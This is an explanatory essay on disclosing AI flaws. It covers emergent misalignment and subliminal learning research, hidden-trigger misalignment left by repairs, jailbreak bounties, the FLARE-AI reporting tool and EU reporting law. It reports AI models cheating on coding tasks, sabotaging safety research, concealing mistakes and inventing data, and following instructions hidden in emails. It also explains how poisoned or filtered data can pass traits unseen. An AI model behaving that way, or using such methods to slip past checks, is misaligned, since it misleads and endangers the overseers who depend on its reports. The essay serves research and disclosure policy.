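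The companies had a strong reason to act because the attack exposed their own trade secrets. When a model reproduces its training data, it mostly harms outsiders, such as a person whose phone number appears in the data or an author whose book is copied. A developer may take a report of this seriously, but it has less to lose if it adds a filter and does nothing more.

Ninety days gave OpenAI enough time to block the prompt used in the ChatGPT attack, but probably not enough to train a replacement model. Keeping the attack secret was still worthwhile, because publishing in August would have given attackers a cheap way to collect personal details before OpenAI could respond. About 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and as far as the researchers knew, none had noticed how readily it could leak its training data.

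A longer embargo might not have helped. Researchers had already shown that language models memorise text, so only the prompt and the scale of the leak were new. OpenAI had not publicly promised to retrain the model if it got more time. Once the filter was in place, further delay would mainly have kept other developers from testing their own chatbots for the same weakness.

Publishing in the books case while some systems were still vulnerable also seems reasonable. Anyone who wants a copy of a famous novel has easier ways to get one, so publication put few people at risk. It also gave courts and authors evidence they had lacked. In two US copyright cases decided before the study, the judges noted that the plaintiffs offered no compelling evidence of models reproducing their works. If the method had recovered medical records instead, the researchers would have had good reason to withhold it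 for longer.

### Open-weight copies that nobody can recall

The makers of LLaMA and Falcon could not respond as OpenAI did, because copies of their models run on other people's computers, where the makers cannot install a filter or withdraw the weights. Users can also remove any safeguards that came with the model, for instance by fine-tuning it.

Having the weights also makes memorisation easier to measure, because a researcher can calculate the probability the model assigns to any passage without waiting for the model to write it. But the researcher must already have the passage, so this mostly helps someone like an author checking whether a model has stored a particular book. A thief looking for unknown phone numbers would still have to generate a great deal of text and work out which numbers were real.

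Once told of the flaw, the maker can remove duplicates and personal details from the data for its next model, and can warn users on the download page that the current model may reproduce parts of its training data. Companies that have built products on the model can then filter its output or switch to another model. The maker rarely knows all of these companies, so most will hear of the problem only from a public announcement.

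An embargo on findings about open-weight models therefore has a drawback and, in this case, few benefits. The 2023 team used attacks from the existing literature on the open models, so it had no new prompt to keep secret. It could have published those results as soon as they were ready and withheld only the ChatGPT attack until November. A short delay would make sense if the maker needed time to prepare guidance or a replacement.

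Even a court could not recall every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. Cooper and colleagues point out that US copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing material, which could include a model that has memorised a book. Such an order could force a developer to delete its weights and close the official download page, but thousands of other people might still have the file.

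## Harmful side effects of fine-tuning and distillation

Two findings from 2025 show that ordinary training steps can cause harm without an attacker, whereas text that a model has memorised usually does harm only after somebody extracts it. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Many companies use fine-tuning and distillation, so either effect could appear in several companies' models at once.

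### Insecure code and harmful advice

Researchers first described emergent misalignment in a February 2025 preprint. Nearly a year later, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reviewed the result and added new experiments in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*.

In the original experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, on 6,000 coding requests. Each was paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and did not mention it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen.

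The team then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. About 20% were misaligned, meaning they went against what the developers of a helpful assistant intend. Some recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology or declared that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models were hardly affected. The team chose the questions, so these figures do not predict how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

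Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned when the team trained it on secure code, or on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example for a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad misbehaviour, while the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters more than their content. Someone who gives a beginner insecure code without saying so is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and the model may learn to imitate that sort of person.

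Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also make a model misaligned. In another experiment, the team instructed GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue almost 15,000 number sequences, and removed the instruction before using the sequences as training data. The resulting models gave misaligned answers mostly when a question was laid out like the training examples. The models trained on insecure code also misbehaved more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A tester who asks only ordinary questions can therefore miss the problem.

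The set-up was artificial, but the effect can also arise by accident. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who supervised the research, describes a later experiment at Anthropic that used something close to the company's normal reinforcement learning. As a Claude model learned to cheat on some of its coding tasks, it also developed unrelated bad behaviours. When the researchers used it on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage their safety research. Evans adds that Anthropic found some unintended misalignment in models it had trained to answer every request. The company does not release these models, but uses them internally to measure what its systems could do without safeguards.

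### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues announced the finding they report in *Subliminal Learning* on 22 July 2025. In the main experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter discarded any output that did not fit a strict format, leaving only numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, on those numbers.

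The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The effect also appeared with other animals and trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step mathematics solutions instead of number sequences. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In the mathematics version, the student still became misaligned although the team kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning.

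The evidence suggests that the effect did not come from hints the filters missed. The team read many examples and asked language models to look for hidden traits, but neither method reliably found any. Stronger evidence is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5 should also have been able to learn from any meaningful clue about owls in the numbers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

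An imaginary model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Its preference for owls is a, and it outputs the number a + b. Teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Raising the teacher's a to 0.2 strengthens its preference for owls and changes its output from 0 to 0.2. The student is then trained only on that number. Both of its weights affect the number equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.1. The student now outputs 0.2 and has acquired half of the teacher's preference for owls. But if the student were a different model that outputs b − a, gradient descent would reach 0.2 by raising b to 0.1 and lowering a to −0.1, which would weaken the student's preference for owls.

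Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. In simplified form, write d for the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and g for the gradient of the student's output. The two outputs then differ by about g·d, where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A training step of size η that reduces this gap moves the student's weights by η(g·d)g. To see whether the move points towards the teacher, take its product with d:

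η(g·d)g · d = η(g·d)²

A square is never negative, so the step cannot take the student further from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. The proof covers a single small step from a shared starting point and does not show how strong a trait will be after thousands of steps, so the evidence for a noticeable effect in large models still comes from the experiments.

*Nature* published a version of this study on 15 April 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, the researchers acknowledged two limits. They did not know exactly how the data transmit traits, and a favourite animal is a very simple trait.

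### What developers knew before publication

The main text and acknowledgements of the *Nature* paper on emergent misalignment do not mention that the team warned any developer before releasing the preprint. Cloud and colleagues' announcement does not mention a warning either. Both teams may still have warned developers privately.

People at Anthropic certainly knew about subliminal learning. The two lead researchers worked on it through the company's fellowship programme, one of their co-authors was an Anthropic employee, and the company published the announcement on its research blog. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Alibaba, whose models the team also used, had any notice.

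It is less clear whether AI companies knew about emergent misalignment before the findings were published in February 2025. Betley and colleagues thank an audience at Anthropic for feedback, but do not say whether they spoke to it before or after publication. They also thank OpenAI for computing credits, which a company can grant without knowing what the experiments will find. Before publishing, the team asked researchers who did not know the results what they expected, though not to warn them. Those researchers did not predict the results, according to a comment by Evans quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

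### Replications and rival explanations

The team released its data and code, and other people soon used them. In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, one group repeated the fine-tuning through OpenAI's public service and proposed another explanation, that the insecure code had damaged the controls OpenAI added after pretraining and the model had gone back to its default behaviour.

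Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned a version of Qwen that had only been pretrained and so had no such controls to lose. It often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. If the model's default behaviour were to blame, both fine-tuned versions should have misbehaved. The comparison is imperfect, because the model answered every question with code and the team had to set its questions inside a programming task, but it counts against the idea that damaged controls are the whole explanation.

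OpenAI published its own study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, on 18 June 2025, about four months after the preprint. It reports that training on bad advice about car maintenance and other subjects has the same effect as training on insecure code, and that reinforcement learning can cause it too. Inside GPT-4o, the researchers found a pattern of activity that normally appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. OpenAI suggested that developers could monitor such patterns during training as an early warning.

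Academic researchers have since looked for even earlier signs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how a model would answer particular questions after harmful fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. They also tried several learning schedules, but none clearly reduced the misalignment while teaching the narrow task equally well.

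Other researchers reproduced subliminal learning in Google's Gemma model in 2025. In June 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* challenged the original explanation of the effect. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the effect depends on LoRA, developers could avoid it by fine-tuning in another way, without giving up distillation. But the paper could test for this dependence only on open-weight models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

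Filters have also failed in less artificial conditions. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Some versions of Gemini tended to insist that the year could not be 2026, and another Gemini model picked up the habit even though the researchers had filtered out examples of it. Evans doubts that this was subliminal learning in the strict sense, because Google had trained the two models separately. The filters may instead have missed subtle clues in the text.

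### Fixes that passed the usual tests

OpenAI's first repair for emergent misalignment appeared to remove it completely. The company had made a GPT-4o model misaligned by training it on insecure code, and fine-tuning the model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0%. Its researchers also found that mixing in good data could prevent the misalignment, which appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples.

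Other researchers developed inoculation prompting in 2025. During training, the developer adds an instruction saying that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The model can learn the behaviour as obedience to an unusual request, which makes it less likely to become a worse assistant in general. Anthropic has used the technique in training its commercial models.

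In April 2026, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed in *Conditional misalignment* that all three remedies can leave the problem in place but make it harder to find. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the usual tests, but when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code was 5% of the mixture.

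Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a question about making money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A company could test such a model for weeks without asking about the sea, and so miss a fault that a customer planning a fishing trip might trigger on the first day.

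Further training on good data did not reliably help either. After training models on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat, but questions with coding cues still brought out misaligned answers. OpenAI had used secure code for its repair, which may work better because it resembles the original bad data. But a rate of 0% misaligned answers on ordinary questions is weak evidence that the repair worked, since the models with hidden faults scored nearly as well.

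Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. The training instruction could trigger misalignment, and so could harmless instructions with similar wording, even ones with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but did not disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, as they probably do in Anthropic's commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the three remedies useful because they make misbehaviour rarer.

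*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) reports that an instruction is more likely to bring back the bad behaviour if it produces internal activity similar to that produced by the training instruction. Developers could use this to choose which instructions to test. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), which announced the *Homeopathic Learning* research, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that dilution can also undermine inoculation prompting. They trained a small model on examples of cheating that came with an inoculation prompt. With that prompt, 7% of the model's answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they diluted the cheating examples to 20% of the data, the rate rose to 16%.

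### Whether an embargo would have helped

A 90-day embargo starting on the date of the emergent misalignment preprint would have ended by late May 2025, before OpenAI published any repair. An embargo lasting until a repair was ready might have ended in June, with an announcement that 120 examples were enough to repair the model. Evidence that such repairs can hide the problem came ten months later.

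Openness clearly sped up some of this work. OpenAI credits the original study with inspiring substantial research by others, and the group that proposed the rival explanation needed the released dataset. But four of the five researchers behind *Conditional misalignment* had also worked on the *Nature* paper, and they could have continued under an embargo. They could not so easily have tested other people's remedies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and outside academics developed those in response to the published finding. Dubiński and colleagues also corrected one of the original results. The training set in which users asked for insecure code had seemed harmless in 2025, but GPT-4.1 models trained on it misbehaved when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

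Keeping the finding secret would have denied attackers relatively little, because anyone who can fine-tune a model on insecure code can also train it directly on something worse. The finding is more useful to someone who wants to get past a check on training data. Betley and colleagues point out that companies that let customers fine-tune their models may find attacks harder to recognise, because the data need not contain every kind of harm that results. Giving those companies a week or two of private notice and a copy of the 6,000 examples would have let them test whether their checks caught the dataset, and would have taken the researchers very little effort.

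An embargo on subliminal learning would have done more direct harm, because developers who hadn't been told would have kept distilling from related models and trusting their filters. Developers who knew of the finding could take a precaution the same day by choosing a teacher that did not share the student's starting model. The precaution is only partial, since Evans says that traits can occasionally pass between unrelated models and the Gemini case shows that they can spread in other ways. An attacker could also use the finding by publishing harmless-looking data from a misaligned copy of a popular open-weight model for other people to train on. But nobody had a reliable filter against this in 2025, so a delay would not have given developers a fix to install.

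### Vulnerability, safety flaw or research result

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on its own archive of old code, which is full of security mistakes, and the assistant starts giving customers dangerous medical advice. No attacker is involved, so this does not fit the CVE definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit. If a rival had planted the bad code, the assistant would behave the same way, but this would be data poisoning and might qualify. The classification depends on how the flaw arose, which someone who finds it from outside the company usually cannot see.

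People who find the problem and call it a vulnerability will expect to follow coordinated disclosure, which gives the company time to withdraw or retrain the assistant before the details are published. Keeping the details secret helps less when no attacker is involved, because customers can still encounter the fault by chance.

If the problem is a safety flaw, the people who rely on the assistant have a stronger claim to early notice, because they can stop asking it medical questions even if no one has found the cause. Some reporting proposals use "flaw" broadly enough to include such cases, but companies have only begun to set deadlines for them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how AI agents filled a German wiki in 2026. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security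 breaches and serious harm, but the incident was not clearly either.

OpenAI released its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case. The company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complicated cases, which usually involve other organisations, will take longer. One of the first six reports describes models that tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data during training, with no attacker involved. OpenAI can publish such reports quickly because they concern its own models and it does not have to wait for a fix. The framework is voluntary and does not help an outsider who finds that a training method has affected several companies.

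If the finder calls the same problem a research result, nobody expects them to notify developers privately. Researchers publish when they are ready, and developers find out from the paper. This worked reasonably well for both 2025 findings, which were about how models learn in general and gave no single company a fault to correct. It would work poorly if someone discovered that an assistant already in use gives dangerous advice whenever a question mentions the sea. That person should tell the assistant's developer first, because the developer can restrict it within days. The finder can still publish the general lesson about training without naming the trigger.

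## FLARE-AI and other channels for reaching many developers

Someone who finds a flaw in a shared training method needs a reporting address for every developer that used the method, and many AI companies don't publish one. FLARE-AI, a free online tool released in July 2026, is meant to let the finder write one report and send it to everyone affected. Some of the largest developers have also agreed to warn each other directly.

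### What vendors' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely heavily on AI. They found policies or security contacts for 168. The other 96, or 36%, had no public way to report a flaw.

They then sorted all 264 companies by their attitude to AI flaws. Only 17% were proactive, meaning they explained which AI problems people could report and how. Another 44% had a reporting channel but did not mention AI. The remaining 39% were restrictive, either because they had no channel (96 companies) or because they refused AI reports outright (seven). Companies that don't mention AI may still act on a report. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed AI flaws although its policy does not mention them.

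Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked a channel, which was better than average. Vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with 68% lacking one. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these products harder to reach. But customers use these platforms to build their own models, so their vendors are among the first people a finder would want to tell about a flawed training method.

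A company with a reporting channel may still turn down a report about training. Seven policies mentioned data poisoning, and six of them accepted reports of it. Policies were more divided on harmful output, with ten accepting reports of it and twelve excluding them. A finder who can describe a training flaw as an attack therefore has a better chance of having the report accepted than one who has noticed a side effect such as emergent misalignment. OpenAI excluded model problems from its bug bounty, which pays finders, because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". That description fits most flaws in training methods. OpenAI accepts such reports through a separate form but does not pay for them.

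Finders also have to contact every company themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The forms also differ, with four compulsory fields in OpenAI's bug bounty form and up to 20 in CISA's. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

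### Bounty terms that silence finders

Some bounty programmes may prevent a finder from warning anyone else. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) examines how developers handle jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms cover "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" unless the company consents to disclosure. OpenAI's cover all findings and communications. Neither set of terms clearly lets a finder tell another developer whose model has the same weakness.

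Secrecy before a fix is easy to defend, since a working jailbreak of this kind could contribute to mass murder. It is harder to defend silencing the finder after the fix, or barring them from ever telling other affected developers. When the flaw is in a training method, the bar on telling other developers does more damage. Suppose company A, which sells one of the assistants trained with the invented email recipe, runs a bounty on these terms. A finder who accepts them might see A repair its own assistant and still be unable to warn B or D.

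Anthropic offers different terms in its programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. The programme pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the US government cut off access to the model over its cyber capabilities.

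Both critics have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. That is one person's experience, but anyone can check the bounty terms. A finder who suspects that a flaw affects several companies should read those terms before submitting.

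### Two proposals for shared reporting

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) tries to settle what counts as a flaw in a model. Because models are expected to make some mistakes, one email that gets past a spam filter proves little, but a reliable way of getting any email past it is worth reporting. Under the proposal, each developer would publish a detailed model card, a document that states what the model is for and which known problems the developer does not intend to fix soon. A flaw would be unexpected behaviour outside those stated limits.

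The finder would send the developer sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer could reject the report if the samples did not support it, if the problem was out of scope, or if the finder had picked unrepresentative examples. The finder could then appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the developer's confidential data without showing it to the finder. Once the developer accepted a report, its samples would be used to test later versions of the model. Hundreds of people tried the approach at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024.

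Repeating the samples would work well for training flaws, because a developer could use them to check whether retraining had worked. The panel could also settle a dispute over whether A's assistant follows orders inside emails. But the process involves one developer and one model card at a time. The email recipe has no card, and nobody in the process is assigned to look for other companies that used the recipe.

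A year later, a group of 34 authors proposed a body that would do that job. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarised the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They were concerned with transferable flaws, which are found in one model but also appear in other developers' models. Finders would send a standard report to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to the affected data providers, model developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. The centre would set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

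This is much closer to what disclosing a flawed training method requires, particularly because the recipients include data providers. Longpre and Appel acknowledged that it would be hard to list everyone who might benefit from a report, because companies build models into their products without telling the public. The centre's staff would have to solve that problem case by case. Nobody has set the centre up, but several of the people who proposed it went on to build a reporting tool.

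### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while designing FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI). The experts included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had found in their own work.

The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the software blocks the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. A flaw that attackers could use but that has not yet harmed anyone is filed as a vulnerability report.

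Only six of the form's fields are compulsory, though a reporter can fill in up to 30. Finders wanted a short form, while the developers who would receive the reports wanted detail. Developers would struggle to reproduce a problem without knowing which version of a model the finder had used, and whether the finder had reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

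At the last step, the software suggests recipients. If the reporter has tagged a particular model, the list automatically includes its developer, along with suitable coordinators and databases. The reporter can change the selection, choosing from dozens of organisations, or download the report and send it personally. Developers are meant to receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only the public information. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports by default, so attackers have no single collection of unfixed flaws to steal.

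Most of FLARE-AI's delivery system was unfinished when the tool came out on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, the reporter got a list of recipients and a file to send. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives the number of users, and Longpre and colleagues left the tool's effect on reporting rates and coordination to future research. It is therefore too early to tell whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner.

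Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, says in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that such reporting schemes can attract large numbers of reports, many of them minor, and that they need credible organisations behind them. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would require NIST to set standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of them. This would provide official backing, but people would learn of a flaw from the database only if they checked it or someone sent them a notice.

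### What CERT/CC does with a report

FLARE-AI's software can send a report to several addresses, but a person still has to work out who else has the same flaw. CERT/CC is the recipient best placed to do this. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's existing online system for handling reports of software flaws. Staff from CERT/CC and a related AI security team review the reports and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also issue CVE IDs and publish notices.

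CERT/CC does not run FLARE-AI or see every report. A reporter can send it a copy, and it then decides whether to take the case. Its staff advised on the tool's design. One of them, Lauren McIlvenny, said that a reporter who notices a problem in one model does not usually check whether other vendors' models share it, and that CERT/CC could look across platforms.

For software, CERT/CC can often start that search from a list of products that contain the faulty component. No such list exists for training methods, but staff could at least ask the likely developers whether they used a particular recipe.

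### The email recipe in the form

Suppose a finder discovers that A's assistant follows instructions hidden in emails, and A's documentation mentions the published recipe. The finder suspects that the recipe causes this but has not tested any other company's assistant. The main parts of the form would work as follows.

| Part of the form | What the finder could enter | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
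| Opening questions | No harm so far, but an attacker could use the flaw | Nothing; this becomes a vulnerability report |
| Affected system | A's assistant, its version and how the finder reached it | B and D also used the recipe, but the finder doesn't know that |
| Policy violated | A's terms, which the software links to once the finder selects A | A published recipe has no terms of use |
| Steps to reproduce | An email that makes A's assistant forward messages | The email is a working attack, and other assistants may need different wording |
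| Likely cause | The recipe | The cause does not determine who receives the report |

The second and third rows depend on a named system. The fourth does too in practice, because the finder can describe only what happened with A's assistant. The last row matters most for a training method. Longpre and colleagues list several things that determine where a report goes, including the tagged model, the type of flaw, the kind of harm and the country, but the training method is not among them. A finder who names the training method as the cause gives a careful reader at CERT/CC a valuable clue, but the software will not use it to look for B or D.

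If the finder tags A, the suggested recipients would be A, CERT/CC and probably one or more databases. B and D would hear about the flaw only if CERT/CC found them or the finder added them by hand. The finder could select every developer on the list, but that would send a working attack to many companies that had never used the recipe, and a small company like D might not be listed. The report also wouldn't reach the researchers who wrote the recipe, the maintainers of any training library that includes it, or developers who plan to use it next month and have no affected product yet.

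Someone who found the flaw by reading the paper, without testing any assistant, could choose "unknown" as the affected system. Security researchers asked for this option so that people who could not identify a model would not have to guess. The report can then go ahead, but the software has no developer to add.

A sample report in the FLARE-AI paper shows how easily a report can omit a second affected developer. It describes the 2024 attack that recovered some of the weights of commercial models. The sample tags OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as the places to disclose the flaw, although Google's models had the same weakness. The sample only illustrates the file format, but someone rushing to report a real flaw might well fill in the form the same way.

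Longpre and colleagues know about this gap and leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model. Adding a field for the training method would be easy, but matching the method to developers would be harder because they would have to tell someone which methods they use. They might tell CERT/CC in confidence if it used the information only to send them warnings.

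### Direct sharing among developers

Large developers can contact one another directly instead of using forms. In 2023 Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* described a pilot in which the company and other AI laboratories would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic did not name the other laboratories or describe any case. In 2024 Anthropic said it had briefed other developers about an attack before publishing it.

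The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, has since made the practice more formal. In congressional testimony, its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. Company lawyers and technical experts had spent about a year defining what it should cover.

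The agreement has three categories: vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons. The first is the most relevant to training methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives data poisoning as an example, so the email recipe would almost certainly qualify. A harmful side effect with no attacker is less certain to qualify because all the examples in this category are forms of attack, but the definition includes flaws that compromise a model's safety or intended functionality.

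Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. A comment under *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so it is unclear how, or whether, anyone would enforce it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use it.

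Developers can share information with governments too. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on how companies can report and exchange details of security threats to AI, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes informal briefings where a developer might tell an agency about early findings from its own testing. It argues that companies need clearer legal protection before they will share more.

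### A closed group or an open coordinator

The Forum's main advantage is speed. Six companies with agreed terms can pass on a warning without first debating who should receive it, while CERT/CC has to assess a report and then search for the affected companies. The Forum's members also have many users between them, so a filter at each company would protect many people quickly. However, a warning goes out only when a member learns of a flaw and chooses to share it. A finder outside the group has to report to one member and hope that it tells the others.

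A small group should also leak less, although each company would have to involve quite a few of its own staff to test its models and prepare a response. The difference may not be large, because leaks from CERT/CC's cases have been rare and a coordinator can limit the risk by giving full details only to companies that confirm they used the method.

Competition affects both arrangements. A member that reports a flaw in its own training tells rivals something about how it builds its models, so it has a good reason to keep quiet when sharing is voluntary. A coordinator could pass on the warning without identifying the source. Members that do share gain a head start over everyone outside the group, as the largest cloud companies did with Spectre and Meltdown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would avoid this with an independent clearinghouse that notifies every affected laboratory and the relevant governments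 at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also pay finders from a fund provided by developers and publish how long each model took to fix.

The strongest argument against relying on the Forum is that many users of a training method are outside it. Small companies are probably more likely than Google or OpenAI to take a recipe straight from a paper, because they have fewer researchers to develop their own. Academics who wrote the recipe may know of a safe variant, or could test one quickly, but they would not hear of the problem. Some makers of open-weight models are members, including Meta (LLaMA) and Google (Gemma), but Alibaba is not, and many other developers fine-tune its Qwen models.

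An open coordinator can reach these people, but many are poorly prepared to receive a warning. More than a third of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no address for reports. Even a company that has one may hesitate to acknowledge a report, because doing so can create legal duties or give a future plaintiff evidence that it knew of the danger. CERT/CC could contact such companies repeatedly and publish on a fixed date if they did not answer, which a lone finder usually could not do.

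For the email recipe, the finder should therefore tell A and CERT/CC on the same day. If A belongs to the Forum, A can alert the other members while CERT/CC looks for companies like B and D. The finder should also tell CERT/CC which recipe is suspected and why, and ask it to contact the recipe's authors, since neither FLARE-AI's routing nor the Forum's agreement would reach them.

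## Reporting laws in the European Union and China

Even if a finder reports the email recipe only to company A and CERT/CC, a government may learn of the flaw, because some laws require companies to report what they know. EU law mostly requires reports only after someone exploits a flaw or it causes harm. Chinese law can require a supplier to report a flaw within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it.

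### What manufacturers must report in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of the rules apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, a term that covers anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. Organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software have lighter reporting duties.

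A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it learns of reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it in someone's system without permission. It must also report severe incidents, such as an attack that plants malicious code in its product. A private report from a finder normally triggers neither duty. If a finder shows A that a test email makes A's assistant forward messages from the finder's own account, A has learned of a vulnerability, but nobody malicious has exploited it.

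If a criminal then sends such an email to one of A's customers, A must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attack. Within 72 hours, it must describe the product, the general nature of the flaw and what users can do. A final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For a training flaw, that measure could be a filter, so the final report might be due months before the retrained model is ready.

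According to *CRA reporting obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a customer complaint or a media report can start the time limit for reporting. The duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, so it could cover an old model that people still run. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for flaws.

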